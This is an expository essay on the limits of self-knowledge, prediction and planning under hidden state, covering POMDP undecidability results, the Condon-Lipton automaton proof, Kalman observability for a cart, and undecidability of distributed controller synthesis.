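The post *distilling the internal model principle* applies a related idea from control theory to an interpretable AI that has to track a superintelligent one. Each state of the superintelligent AI is mapped to a state of the interpretable AI. Many states can map to the same one, so the interpretable AI can be much simpler. For its predictions to be exact, though, states that map to the same state must lead to states that also map to the same state. If they don't, the interpretable AI's state is consistent with more than one future, which is the problem of the coarse self-model.

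Incomplete self-knowledge sometimes prevents self-control. Suppose the thermostat's sensor may have drifted so that it reads five degrees too high. A reading of 22 degrees could mean that the room is at 22 and the sensor is fine, or that the room is at 17 and the sensor has drifted. The heater should be off in the first case and on in the second, but the thermostat is in the same state in both. It can't use the sensor to check itself. This is the situation in the first clause of Theorem 1. A second thermometer could reveal a disagreement, and a third could help show which one is wrong.

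A controller's inability to distinguish two states matters for control only if those states require different actions. Even then, the controller may be able to act in a way that reveals the difference or removes it. Engineers, for example, routinely control linear systems using measurements that leave part of the state hidden. Breuer's theorem guarantees that some states are indistinguishable, but it doesn't determine which actions they require.

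### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

A program can hold its own complete text, as the recursion theorem shows, but in general it can't hold a complete and current record of its whole memory. Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head is therefore true only of some kinds of self-description.

If a program stores a record of its computer's memory in that memory, the record is part of what it describes. If the memory has n bits and the record has n − 10, the record can uniquely identify at most one in 1,024 of the memory's possible states. A full record of an arbitrary state would need all n bits. The memory's state is trivially a complete description of itself, but it isn't a separate copy that the program could examine or use to predict what the memory will contain next.

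The limit applies to arbitrary states, so a program may still be able to store a complete description of itself in some particular states. For example, a program that leaves almost all of its memory blank can store a short description of the part in use and note that the rest is blank. With care, this description can also cover the bytes that contain it, much as a program can print its own source code. A program can also save a complete snapshot of its state to an external disk and examine it piece by piece, but the snapshot will then be out of date, and the disk will be part of a larger system that has no such record of itself.

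Svozil uses a general form of Cantor's theorem to suggest that no non-trivial system can express all its own properties. A computer's memory has fewer states than properties, but the computer doesn't need to express them all at once. To check whether two of its bits are equal, for example, it only has to compare them when the question arises.

Even an observer with complete access to its own state may be unable to learn everything about something else. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies this limit in a model of classical particles that follow deterministic laws. Each observer is a collection of particles, and some feature of its state, such as the positions of all its particles or the complete state, serves as its record. The observer learns about an object by interacting with it. To interpret the record, it also needs to know what interaction took place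 and what states its own particles might have started in.

The limits depend on these starting states and on what the observer measures. Gonda and colleagues find that observers can generally infer less about the object's state after the interaction than about its state before. The strictest requirement can be repeatability, meaning that performing the measurement again gives the same result. Under this requirement, an observer that starts with only partial information about its own particles, and whose record is its complete state, can learn at most half of the object's variables.

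An observer can measure an object's position by letting one of its own particles interact with the object. This changes the object's momentum by an amount that depends on the momentum of the observer's particle. Measuring the object's momentum with another particle similarly changes the object's position. If the observer didn't know the second particle's state beforehand, it can't ensure that this change is zero, so repeating the position measurement will usually give a different result. Gonda and colleagues stress that limits like this depend on which interactions are physically possible and what information is available at the start, whereas Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of physics.

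### What an agent's behaviour reveals

An outside observer's model of an agent doesn't have to fit inside the agent, but the observer may only be able to see what the agent does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an AI system's choices in a new situation from its behaviour alone. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model is accurate about the effects of the system's decisions in the situation where people have observed it.

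Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure condition. Of all patients, 20% have the condition and do well on treatment 0, and 40% have it and do well on treatment 1. The AI now has to choose a treatment for patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives all of them the condition. The data don't show how the AI expects the 60% without the condition to respond once they have it, so in its model treatment 0 could succeed for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment 1 for 40% to 100%.

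These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the data equally well. In one, the success rates are 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, and in the other they are 80% and 40%. They prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative's worst case is better than that decision's best case. Ruling out a decision is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data. In the example, if nearly all patients had the condition to begin with, the ranges would be narrow and the observer might be able to predict the AI's choice with certainty.

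An observer who can also set the agent tasks may learn much more. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that if an agent performs nearly optimally on a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can approximately reconstruct its environment from its choices. Earlier work had shown this for deterministic agents that see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes choose at random.

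The method infers a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose an action leads to a certain result with an unknown probability p. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals, getting the result at most k times or more than k times, and then to try the action 100 times. If p is 0.3, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. By varying k, the observer finds that the agent switches at about 30 and infers that p is about 0.3. For agents that choose at random, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, so quadrupling n halves this bound.

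## Planning when the state is hidden

Cifuentes's theorem applies to agents that already act nearly optimally while seeing only part of their environment's state. Working out how such an agent should act is a separate problem. A planner may have no method for telling whether a good plan exists, even if it has an exact description of the environment, unlimited time and no need to think about itself.

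### Beliefs about a hidden state

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finitely many states, actions and signals. At each step the agent chooses an action, the system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal. The probability of each combination of new state and signal depends only on the current state and the action. The agent knows these probabilities but doesn't see the state. Its aim may be to reach a target state or to collect as much reward as possible. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) give the example of an office robot that picks up mail. The robot can check for mail only in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it.

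An agent in a POMDP resembles Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's article. Both act on a system from outside, so they can plan without a model of themselves.

Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of each state given all the actions and signals so far. For example, suppose the delivery robot in the hotel corridor starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of the hotel's two floors, then takes the lift up. From floor 1, the lift reaches floor 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. From floor 2, it can't go any higher. Before looking around, the robot should give floor 2 a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and floor 1 a probability of 0.1.

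Its camera now registers a red carpet. Suppose the camera registers red 90% of the time on floor 1 and 20% of the time on floor 2. The probability of being on floor 1 and seeing red is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and for floor 2 it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.27, gives the new belief of 1/3 for floor 1 and 2/3 for floor 2.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, state the general rule. Let b(r) be the old probability of state r, and let T(o, q | r, a) be the probability that action a in state r leads to state q with signal o. Then the new probability of q is

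b′(q) = (1/N) Σ b(r) · T(o, q | r, a),

where the sum runs over all states r, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its future. We can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new system that the agent sees completely. But even with two floors there are infinitely many possible beliefs, since the probability of floor 2 can be any number from 0 to 1.

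### When the agent can see the state

If every signal reveals the state, the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. Planning is then much easier, because the agent needs only one action for each state.

Suppose the robot always knows its floor and wants to reach floor 2, but half of the lift's failures jam it permanently. Let v be the robot's chance of ever reaching floor 2 from floor 1. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails but can be repeated with probability 0.1, and jams the lift with probability 0.1. So v = 0.8 + 0.1v, which gives v = 8/9. A larger problem has one such unknown for each state, and each equation uses the available action that gives the highest chance. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves the system in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length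 of the problem's description.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted that when the agent can see the state, polynomial-time methods also exist for maximising reward before a deadline, discounted reward (where later rewards count for less), and average reward over infinite time. They left open how hard the infinite-time problems become when the agent can't see the state.

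### A plan as a word

An agent that receives no useful signals has nothing to react to, so its plan is a list of actions. The system it acts on is then a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one letter at a time and can choose its next state at random. The letters are the agent's actions, and the plan's chance of success is the chance that the machine ends in an accepting state.

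Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power of Randomness*, recalls how Anne Condon asked him about such machines during a winter visit to Madison. She described each of two letters by a matrix of probabilities. Suppose we know that either some word gives an acceptance probability above 2/3, or every word gives one below 1/3. Can we work out which? Lipton at first guessed that a program could decide this. Together they proved in 1989 that no program can, and Condon and Lipton (2005), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, give the proof in detail. (Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda had proved in 1969 that no program can decide whether some word exceeds a given probability, but without a gap between the two cases.)

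The proof turns the halting problem into a question about words. This version and its numbers come from *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024).

1. Start with a two-counter machine, which has a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can do anything a Turing machine can, so no program can decide which of them halt.
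2. Write a run of this machine as a word. For each step, write as many 0s as the first counter holds, then as many 1s as the second holds, and then a letter for the current instruction.
3. Build an automaton that reads the word and checks whether it describes a run that halts. The automaton can easily check that the run starts correctly, follows the instructions and ends at the halting instruction. But it has finitely many states and the counters can grow without limit, so it can't count the 0s and compare their number with the next step's. It uses coins instead.

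Suppose the automaton has to check whether a block of i letters a and a block of j letters b have the same length. It keeps track of i − j modulo 12, which takes only 12 states, and outputs "different" if the remainder isn't zero. Otherwise, the lengths are equal or differ by at least 12. While reading, the automaton also flips four coins and remembers whether each one has come up heads every time. With 10 a's and 22 b's, the flips are as follows.

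| Coin | When the automaton flips it | Number of flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Twice for each a | 20 |
| Orange | Twice for each b | 44 |
| Blue | Once for each letter | 32 |
| Green | Once for each letter | 32 |

The automaton outputs "different" if red or orange always came up heads and neither blue nor green did. It outputs "same" if blue or green always came up heads and neither red nor orange did, and "undecided" otherwise. If the blocks have the same length, it flips all four coins equally often, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the lengths differ, either red or orange gets fewer flips than blue and green. In the example, red has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of always coming up heads, while the chance that blue or green does is at most 1 in 2³¹, so "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "same".

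The automaton makes such a check for every change in the counters. It classifies the run as "correct" if all the checks output "same" and as "incorrect" if they all output "different"; otherwise it ignores the run. For a genuine run, "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely. For a run with even one wrong count, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

Almost every reading ends without a result, so the word has to repeat the run many times. The automaton accepts as soon as it classes one copy as correct. It rejects if it classes ten copies as incorrect before then, or if the word ends first. If the counter machine halts, the automaton accepts a word with enough copies of the machine's run with a probability above 99%, since the chance of ten "incorrect" results in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the machine never halts, every word contains only false runs, and the automaton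 rejects it with a probability of at least 99%. A program that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

In 1981, Rūsiņš Freivalds had used a simpler race between two coins, one for the a's and one for the b's, for automata that can reread the same word. Lipton explains that this wouldn't work here because an automaton that reads only forwards can't check that the next copy is the same as the last, and a false word could have too many a's in one copy and too many b's in the next. Comparing red and orange with blue and green works whichever block is longer, because the smaller of 2i and 2j is less than i + j when i and j differ.

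### What the proof depends on

The automaton has finitely many states, and undecidability doesn't apply to closed, deterministic machines with finite memory. But here infinitely many beliefs about its state are possible. The chance that a fair coin comes up heads on all n flips is 1 in 2ⁿ, so the probabilities in a belief can encode numbers of any size, even though the automaton itself can't store them.

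The coins also have to stay hidden, because an agent that could see them could cheat. Whenever the checks on a false run were going badly, it could make the next blocks so long that every coin almost certainly came up tails at least once. The automaton would ignore that copy, and the agent could try again until a false run happened to pass every check. An agent that can't see the coins doesn't know when to do this.

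The construction depends on self-reference only through the proof that halting is undecidable, as does the reduction that proves Rice's theorem. Nothing in the construction models itself or receives a prediction about itself.

The lack of a limit on the plan's length matters just as much. Rote estimates that if the counter machine halts after m steps, the word needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the machine's run. For a run of ten steps this is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies, so no physical agent could carry out the plan. The theorem concerns what is possible for an agent that can carry out a plan of any length.

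Rote also shows that the difficulty arises even in a small environment. He constructs an automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which no program can decide, for every set of starting-state probabilities, whether some word is accepted with probability above 1/4. In planning terms, the environment, actions and target are fixed, and only the agent's initial belief varies. As with halting, this rules out a single method that works for every initial belief, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one.

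### From automata to planning

An agent that receives no signals is a special case of a POMDP, so any method that worked for all POMDPs would also work for these automata. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) uses this to prove that no program can decide whether a planning problem has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. It proves the same for thresholds on total, average and discounted reward, and on the chance of avoiding certain states. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), presents this as an answer to the question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987.

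Asking for an approximate answer doesn't help, because Condon and Lipton's proof leaves a wide gap between the possible chances of success. For any small ε, we can build the automaton so that the best chance of success is either above 1 − ε or below ε. A program that could always estimate this chance with an error of at most 0.49 would then distinguish the two cases, which no program can do. Always answering "one half" gives an error of at most 0.5, and no program can guarantee a smaller error.

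A planner can still go through all finite plans and compute each one's chance of success, so if a plan exceeds the threshold, it will eventually find one. The best chance found so far also converges to the true maximum from below. But however long the planner has gone without finding a better plan, it has no general way to tell whether it should stop looking. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, describe a similar situation for average reward. Finite-memory plans can come arbitrarily close to the best possible average, so a search will find good ones, but this gives no method for determining what that best average is.

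### Discounting, deadlines and certainty

The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability results to approximation in general, while the 2003 abstract limits the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives. The restriction is necessary because we can approximate a discounted value by planning far enough ahead. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, and no reward is larger than 1. The rewards after the first 100 steps are then worth at most 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ in total, or about 0.0003. The best plan for 100 steps is therefore within 0.0003 of the best plan overall, and we can make this gap as small as we like by planning for more steps.

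This is consistent with the theorem that no program can decide whether a discounted value exceeds a threshold. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, describe the discounted problem simply as undecidable, while Fijalkow and colleagues describe it as approximable to any precision, and both descriptions are right. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the best plan is worth exactly 5. Increasingly precise estimates will give 5 ± 0.0003, then 5 ± 0.0000003, and so on, without ever showing whether the value is above 5. If the value is anything other than 5, a precise enough estimate will show whether it is above or below. For most purposes, an agent that is 0.0003 short of the best plan has lost nothing important, so this kind of undecidability matters much less than the kind with a wide gap.

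A deadline also makes planning decidable, because there are only finitely many plans to compare. With two actions and two signals, a plan for ten steps has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ plans. A planner can avoid writing them all down by working through the possible histories one at a time and reusing the same memory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

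When there is a deadline, planning is easier for an agent that receives no signals. Such an agent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans for ten steps, and we can quickly check how good any one of them is. Bovy and colleagues report that the problem is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. But Condon and Lipton proved that if there is no deadline, the problem is undecidable even for an agent without signals.

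Whether the agent must be certain of success also makes a difference. In the Tiger problem, a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent wants to open the other but can first listen as often as it likes. Suppose that each time it listens, it has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. Once the signals for one side outnumber those for the other by four, the odds that the tiger is on that side are about 1,000 to 1. More listening can improve these odds without limit, so the agent's chance of success can be as close to 1 as we like, but no plan makes it exactly 1.

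A program can decide whether some plan reaches a target with probability exactly 1. It only needs to track which states are still possible, not how probable each one is. A system with ten states has 1,023 nonempty sets of states, so the planner can treat these sets as the states of a finite, fully visible system. In the Tiger problem, both positions of the tiger remain possible however long the agent listens, so the agent can't be certain where the tiger is. Whether the chance of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 depends on the sizes of the probabilities, and this question is undecidable.

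Limiting the agent to a small memory can also help, as *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question remains undecidable if the memory must be finite but may be of any size.

For some more complicated aims, such as avoiding a state from some point on, even whether a plan can succeed with certainty is undecidable. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) explains why knowing the set of possible states is no longer enough. Suppose a machine that works today breaks with probability 1/2 each day, never recovers, and gives no sign of having broken. From tomorrow on, the possible states are always "working" and "broken". After 20 days the chance that it still works is less than one in a million, but the set is the same as after one day. A planner that looks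 only at the set could wrongly conclude that the machine might keep working forever.

### Systems that sometimes reveal their state

In that example, the agent's information gets worse without limit. Belly and colleagues showed that planning becomes easier if something regularly stops this. They call a POMDP strongly revealing if, whenever the system moves to a state, there is some chance that the agent receives a signal that only that state can produce. The hotel robot's problem doesn't meet this condition, because the camera can register a red carpet on both floors. If the camera also read the floor number on the wall 5% of the time, and never misread it, the problem would be strongly revealing.

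Belly and colleagues also define a weaker condition, which requires only that, with probability 1, the agent can deduce the state infinitely often from the signals it has received. They calculate how long this might take. With three states and no nonzero probability below 1/2, for example, the agent has at least a 1/128 chance of learning the state within seven steps. Because of these guarantees, a planner can look only at sets of possible states and still find plans that are certain to succeed, though under the weaker condition this works only for simpler aims. The resulting program did better than three standard reinforcement learning methods on a revealing version of the Tiger problem, but Belly and colleagues trained those methods for only 10,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well they could do with more training.

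In 2025, Asadi and colleagues extended the results for strongly revealing POMDPs from certainty to probability by proving that an exponential-time program can approximate the best chance of reaching a target. Their method reduces an infinite problem to a finite one, much as discounting does. They show that some best plan keeps giving the agent a chance to learn for certain that it has reached the target or that the target is out of reach. If this chance is at least 10% in every ten steps, the probability that the agent still doesn't know after 1,000 steps is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the planner can ignore everything after that.

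The 2026 paper by Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie does the same for average reward over an infinite time. It shows that within a region of the problem where the agent can stay forever, the best long-run average doesn't depend on the agent's initial belief. Suppose two agents start in the same region with different beliefs, and the first learns its state at some point. The second can wait until it learns its own state, then move around the region until it learns that it has reached the state the first agent found. From then on it can copy what the first agent did from that state, and the rewards it missed at the beginning make almost no difference to an infinite average. The planner therefore only has to work out which region to aim for. Whenever the agent learns its state, it can either continue or commit to the best region available from there.

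Their practical example is a set of sensors that either report the exact value or report nothing. If three sensors together measure the whole state, and each independently fails half the time, the agent sees the whole state in one step out of eight on average. But if every reading could be wrong, no single signal reveals the state, however small the errors are.

Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) found another class of POMDPs for which a program can approximate the best chance of reaching a target. They call a POMDP *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it will always know it, although it may never find out. The Tiger problem is posterior-deterministic because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. So is treating a patient whose disease is unknown but doesn't change, if the doctor can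 see everything else about the patient's condition. The hotel robot's problem isn't, because even if the robot knows it is on floor 1, taking the lift and seeing a red carpet leaves it unsure where it is.

The algorithm builds a tree of possible beliefs and computes lower and upper bounds on the best chance of success. The hard part is proving that these bounds always converge. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the number of states that the agent considers possible never increases. If the agent's set of possible states stays within one group of such sets for long enough, either its signals let it distinguish some of those states with arbitrarily high confidence, or only finitely many beliefs can arise. In both cases, the algorithm can stop after finitely many steps with the bounds as close together as required.

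The table compares the results for visible states, strongly revealing POMDPs and POMDPs in general. "EXPTIME-complete" problems are among the hardest that a program can solve in exponential time, and the time hierarchy theorem implies that none of them can be solved in polynomial time.

| Problem | Visible state | Strongly revealing | All POMDPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can expected reward before a deadline reach a threshold? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
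| Approximate the best discounted reward | Polynomial time | Computable | Computable |
| Can the agent reach a target with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the probability come arbitrarily close to 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Approximate the best probability of reaching a target | Polynomial time | Exponential time | Impossible in general |
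| Approximate the best long-run average reward | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | Impossible in general |

The first row shows that occasional revelations don't make every problem easier. Bovy and colleagues proved this with problems in which the agent has a one-in-two chance of seeing the state at each step and must avoid any loss. Over ten steps, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that it never sees the state, and its plan has to work even then. The proof depends on allowing no loss, because an agent that could accept a small loss might ignore such an unlikely case.

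Staying safe is easier to analyse than reaching a target. Fijalkow and colleagues report that a program can approximate the best chance of avoiding bad states forever in every POMDP. However, Madani and colleagues proved that no program can always decide whether this chance exceeds a threshold.

### A cart with a hidden velocity

In many engineering problems, a hidden state causes hardly any difficulty. Consider a cart on a straight track. At each step, its position p increases by its velocity v, and its velocity increases by the controller's push u:

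p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u.

The controller can measure only the position. If it measures 3, doesn't push, and then measures 5, the velocity must be 2. The controller can now bring the cart to rest at position 0 in two steps. A push of −9 takes the cart to position 7 with velocity −7, and a push of 7 then takes it to position 0 with velocity 0.

Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman found general tests for when this is possible. They apply to a system x′ = Ax + Bu with measurement y = Cx, where x lists the n quantities that make up the state. The measurements determine the state if the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n, meaning that n of them are independent. The controller can steer the system to any state if the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B have rank n. For the cart, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the columns are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither pair is proportional, so the cart passes both tests. The tests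 require only a little arithmetic, even though the state can take infinitely many values.

If the controller measured only the velocity, both rows would be (0, 1) and the cart would fail the first test. Two carts with the same velocity at different positions would produce the same measurements forever. The controller therefore couldn't stop the cart at a particular place, though it could still keep it at a particular speed.

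The controller can also act while it is still estimating the state. It can keep estimates of the position and velocity, update both at each step using the equations above, and correct them using the difference between the measured and estimated positions (measured minus estimated). For the cart, it can add twice this difference to the position estimate and once the difference to the velocity estimate. Suppose the position estimate is right at first but the velocity estimate is too low by 2. After one step both estimates are too low by 2, and after another step both are exactly right.

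The pushes don't affect these errors, because each push changes the real velocity and the estimated velocity by the same amount. By the separation principle, an engineer can therefore design the estimator without knowing how the controller will push, and design the controller as if it could see the whole state. The rule u = −(p + 2v) brings the cart to rest at 0 within two steps when p and v are known. Using the estimates instead takes at most two more steps.

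A stronger version covers random disturbances and measurement errors. If these follow a normal distribution and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the pushes, the best controller uses the best estimate exactly as it would use the true state. The belief is then always a normal distribution, so for the cart five numbers describe it completely: two averages, two variances and one covariance. The last three don't depend on what the controller does or measures, so an engineer can calculate them in advance. (All this assumes a single controller that remembers its measurements, not several with different information.)

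The Tiger problem shows why planning in a POMDP usually can't be divided up like this. After listening once, the agent's best estimate is that the tiger is on the side it heard. If it acted as though this were certain, it would open the other door at once and meet the tiger 15% of the time. It does better by listening again, so it has to consider what it will learn from an action when choosing what to do.

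The cart's controller and the agent that writes words for an automaton both lack information about the state, and neither has to model itself. The controller can stop the cart within four steps, but no program can decide in general whether the other agent has a good plan. Missing information therefore doesn't always prevent control, but it can make planning undecidable without any self-reference by the agent. The difference is in how each agent's belief can develop. Measurements of the cart soon correct any error in the controller's belief, whereas the other agent never sees the automaton's coin flips, and the probabilities in its belief can encode an entire computation.

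## Two controllers that cannot see what the other sees

The cart has a single controller that makes and remembers all the measurements. In many systems, several parts share control and each has its own information, like warehouse robots that each see only through their own camera. The designer of such a system may have no method for telling whether suitable programs exist, even if nothing happens by chance.

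### Constructing programs from a specification

In 1957 Alonzo Church asked whether one can automatically construct a circuit from a logical description of what it should do. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, which controls access to a resource that two clients share. Either client can request access at any step. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but never grant access to both clients at once. Engineers write such specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The circuit must satisfy the specification for every possible sequence of requests.

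A program can decide whether a specification for one controller has a solution and construct one if it does. This can take doubly exponential time with the usual temporal logic, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. Finkbeiner explains that the worst case is no harder if the controller sees only some of the inputs. The controller only needs to track which situations are possible, like a planner that must reach its target with certainty.

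In distributed synthesis, we are given a specification and a wiring, which determines the signals each of several controllers receives from the environment and from the others. We must decide whether there are finite-state programs, one for each controller, that together always satisfy the specification. The controllers share a clock, and the designer can coordinate their programs in advance, but each program can respond only to its own inputs.

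*Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) proved that no program can decide this question in general, even for just two controllers with separate private inputs. Gary Peterson and John Reif had already found in 1979 that games for two cooperating players with different information are undecidable, according to *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015).

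### How the controllers check each other

Finkbeiner and Schewe's version of the proof, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, constructs for any Turing machine M a specification that two controllers can satisfy if and only if M halts. Controller A receives a start signal on line a, and controller B receives one on line b. Neither sees the other's line or output. Once started, each must print M's successive configurations symbol by symbol. A configuration is a complete record of M at one step, including its tape, internal state and head position.

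A temporal specification can't directly require each configuration to follow from the one before. Checking this would mean storing a whole configuration, and configurations can grow without limit, whereas a specification has only a fixed amount of memory. Condon and Lipton's automaton had the same problem and got around it by flipping coins. Here the specification compares the outputs of the two controllers instead. If they print two configurations at the same time, a fixed amount of memory is enough to check whether one follows from the other, because each step of a Turing machine changes only the symbols near its head.

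Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on be M's true configurations. The specification has three rules:

1. After its start signal, each controller prints C₁, then C₂, and then further well-formed configurations of any kind.
2. If the controllers simultaneously print two configurations, one of which follows from the other, then the next two configurations they print must be related in the same way.
3. Both controllers must eventually print M's halting state.

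Suppose A starts one configuration earlier than B. For simplicity, the table treats all configurations as equally long.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller A | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ |
| Controller B | waiting | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |

In slot 2, A's configuration follows from B's. By rule 2, A's configuration in slot 3 must follow from C₂, so it must be C₃. But A can't tell when B started, or whether it has started, so A's third configuration must be C₃ in every case. By the same argument with the roles swapped, B's third configuration must also be C₃. This forces A's fourth configuration to be C₄, and so on without end.

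The controllers can therefore satisfy the first two rules only by printing M's true run. If M halts, the run is finite, so two finite-state programs can print it and satisfy rule 3 as well. If M never halts, no programs can satisfy all three rules. A method that worked for every specification would solve the halting problem.

A detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms uses the same kind of cross-check. As in Condon and Lipton's proof, self-reference comes only from the halting theorem. But each controller has to allow for what the other might not know. A's third configuration must be correct because B might have started later. A's fourth must be correct because B's third must be, and B's third must be correct because B can't rule out that A started later.

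Each further configuration adds another level to this reasoning. Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, attribute the undecidability to these growing levels of knowledge about knowledge. They compare it to the problem of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The general who sent the last confirmation doesn't know whether it arrived, however many they exchange.

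### Information forks

Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that the problem is undecidable exactly when the wiring has an information fork, meaning that two controllers each receive information from the environment, directly or through other controllers, that the other can't fully deduce. If there is a fork, no program can decide for every specification whether a solution exists, but without one, a single algorithm can. A quick check shows whether a wiring has a fork.

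The wiring from the proof has a fork because A doesn't receive b and B doesn't receive a. The fork remains even if the controllers see each other's outputs, because the environment can send each controller a private stream of key bits, and the specification can require the controller to flip an output bit whenever the key bit is 1. Each controller then sees the other's encrypted output but can't decrypt it.

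This trick requires specifications that can dictate what the controllers send each other. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) points out that such specifications can in effect break a communication link. If specifications may mention only the whole system's inputs and outputs, the problem is decidable for more wirings.

If the environment also sends line a to B, then B sees everything that A sees, so there is no fork. The cross-check also stops working, because B can tell when both controllers started. In the table, A's third configuration still has to be C₃, but its fourth only has to follow from whatever B prints third. B can choose a false configuration that makes A's fourth look correct. The controllers can therefore print a halting state even if M never halts.

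More generally, if we can rank the controllers so that each has all the information of those below it, a controller can work out what every lower one will do. Berwanger and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this. It first solves the problem as if the best-informed controller chose all the outputs, then discards any solution the others couldn't carry out with the information they have.

For example, suppose A and B each control a lamp, and exactly one lamp must be on at every step. B sees two input lines, a and b, but A sees only a. If B's lamp must copy b with a delay of one step, a single controller with all the information would turn A's lamp on whenever b was off one step earlier. A can't see b, so the algorithm discards this solution and finds that no other exists. If B's lamp must copy a instead, A can turn its own lamp on whenever a was off one step earlier, so the algorithm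 keeps the solution.

Each extra level of the hierarchy can add another exponential to the method's running time. Berwanger and colleagues report that Peterson and Reif proved this growth is unavoidable in general.

Berwanger and colleagues show that the problem remains decidable if the hierarchy changes over time. The hierarchy can also disappear temporarily, provided it always returns and every controller can observe whatever the specification is about. Berwanger and Mathew show that the problem is decidable without any hierarchy if the controllers repeatedly reach common knowledge of the system's state, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. This helps for much the same reason that occasional revelations help a single planner.

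Some controllers have no common clock and exchange information only when they meet. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) assumes that at each meeting the controllers share everything they have learned so far. It shows that the problem is then decidable if the network of possible meetings has no cycles. *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (2021) shows that the problem is undecidable for networks in general, even with this complete sharing.

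### Two copies of the same program

Engineers often prefer to build a system from identical parts because they are easier to make and maintain. In *Symmetric Synthesis*, Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017) ask whether a specification has a solution in which every controller runs the same program. They prove that this question can be undecidable even without an information fork.

In their example, an upstream controller receives a signal from the environment and sends a signal to a downstream controller, which produces the final output. Everything the downstream controller learns comes from the upstream one, so there is no fork. The problem is therefore decidable if the two controllers may run different programs, but undecidable if they must run the same one.

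The proof first gives each copy three input lines and later combines them into a single line that carries the three inputs in turn. The copies again have to print a Turing machine's configurations.

| Input line | Upstream copy receives | Downstream copy receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | its own start signal | its own start signal, forwarded from upstream |
| 2 | the downstream copy's start signal | arbitrary bits, forwarded from upstream |
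| 3 | arbitrary bits | the configurations that the upstream copy prints |

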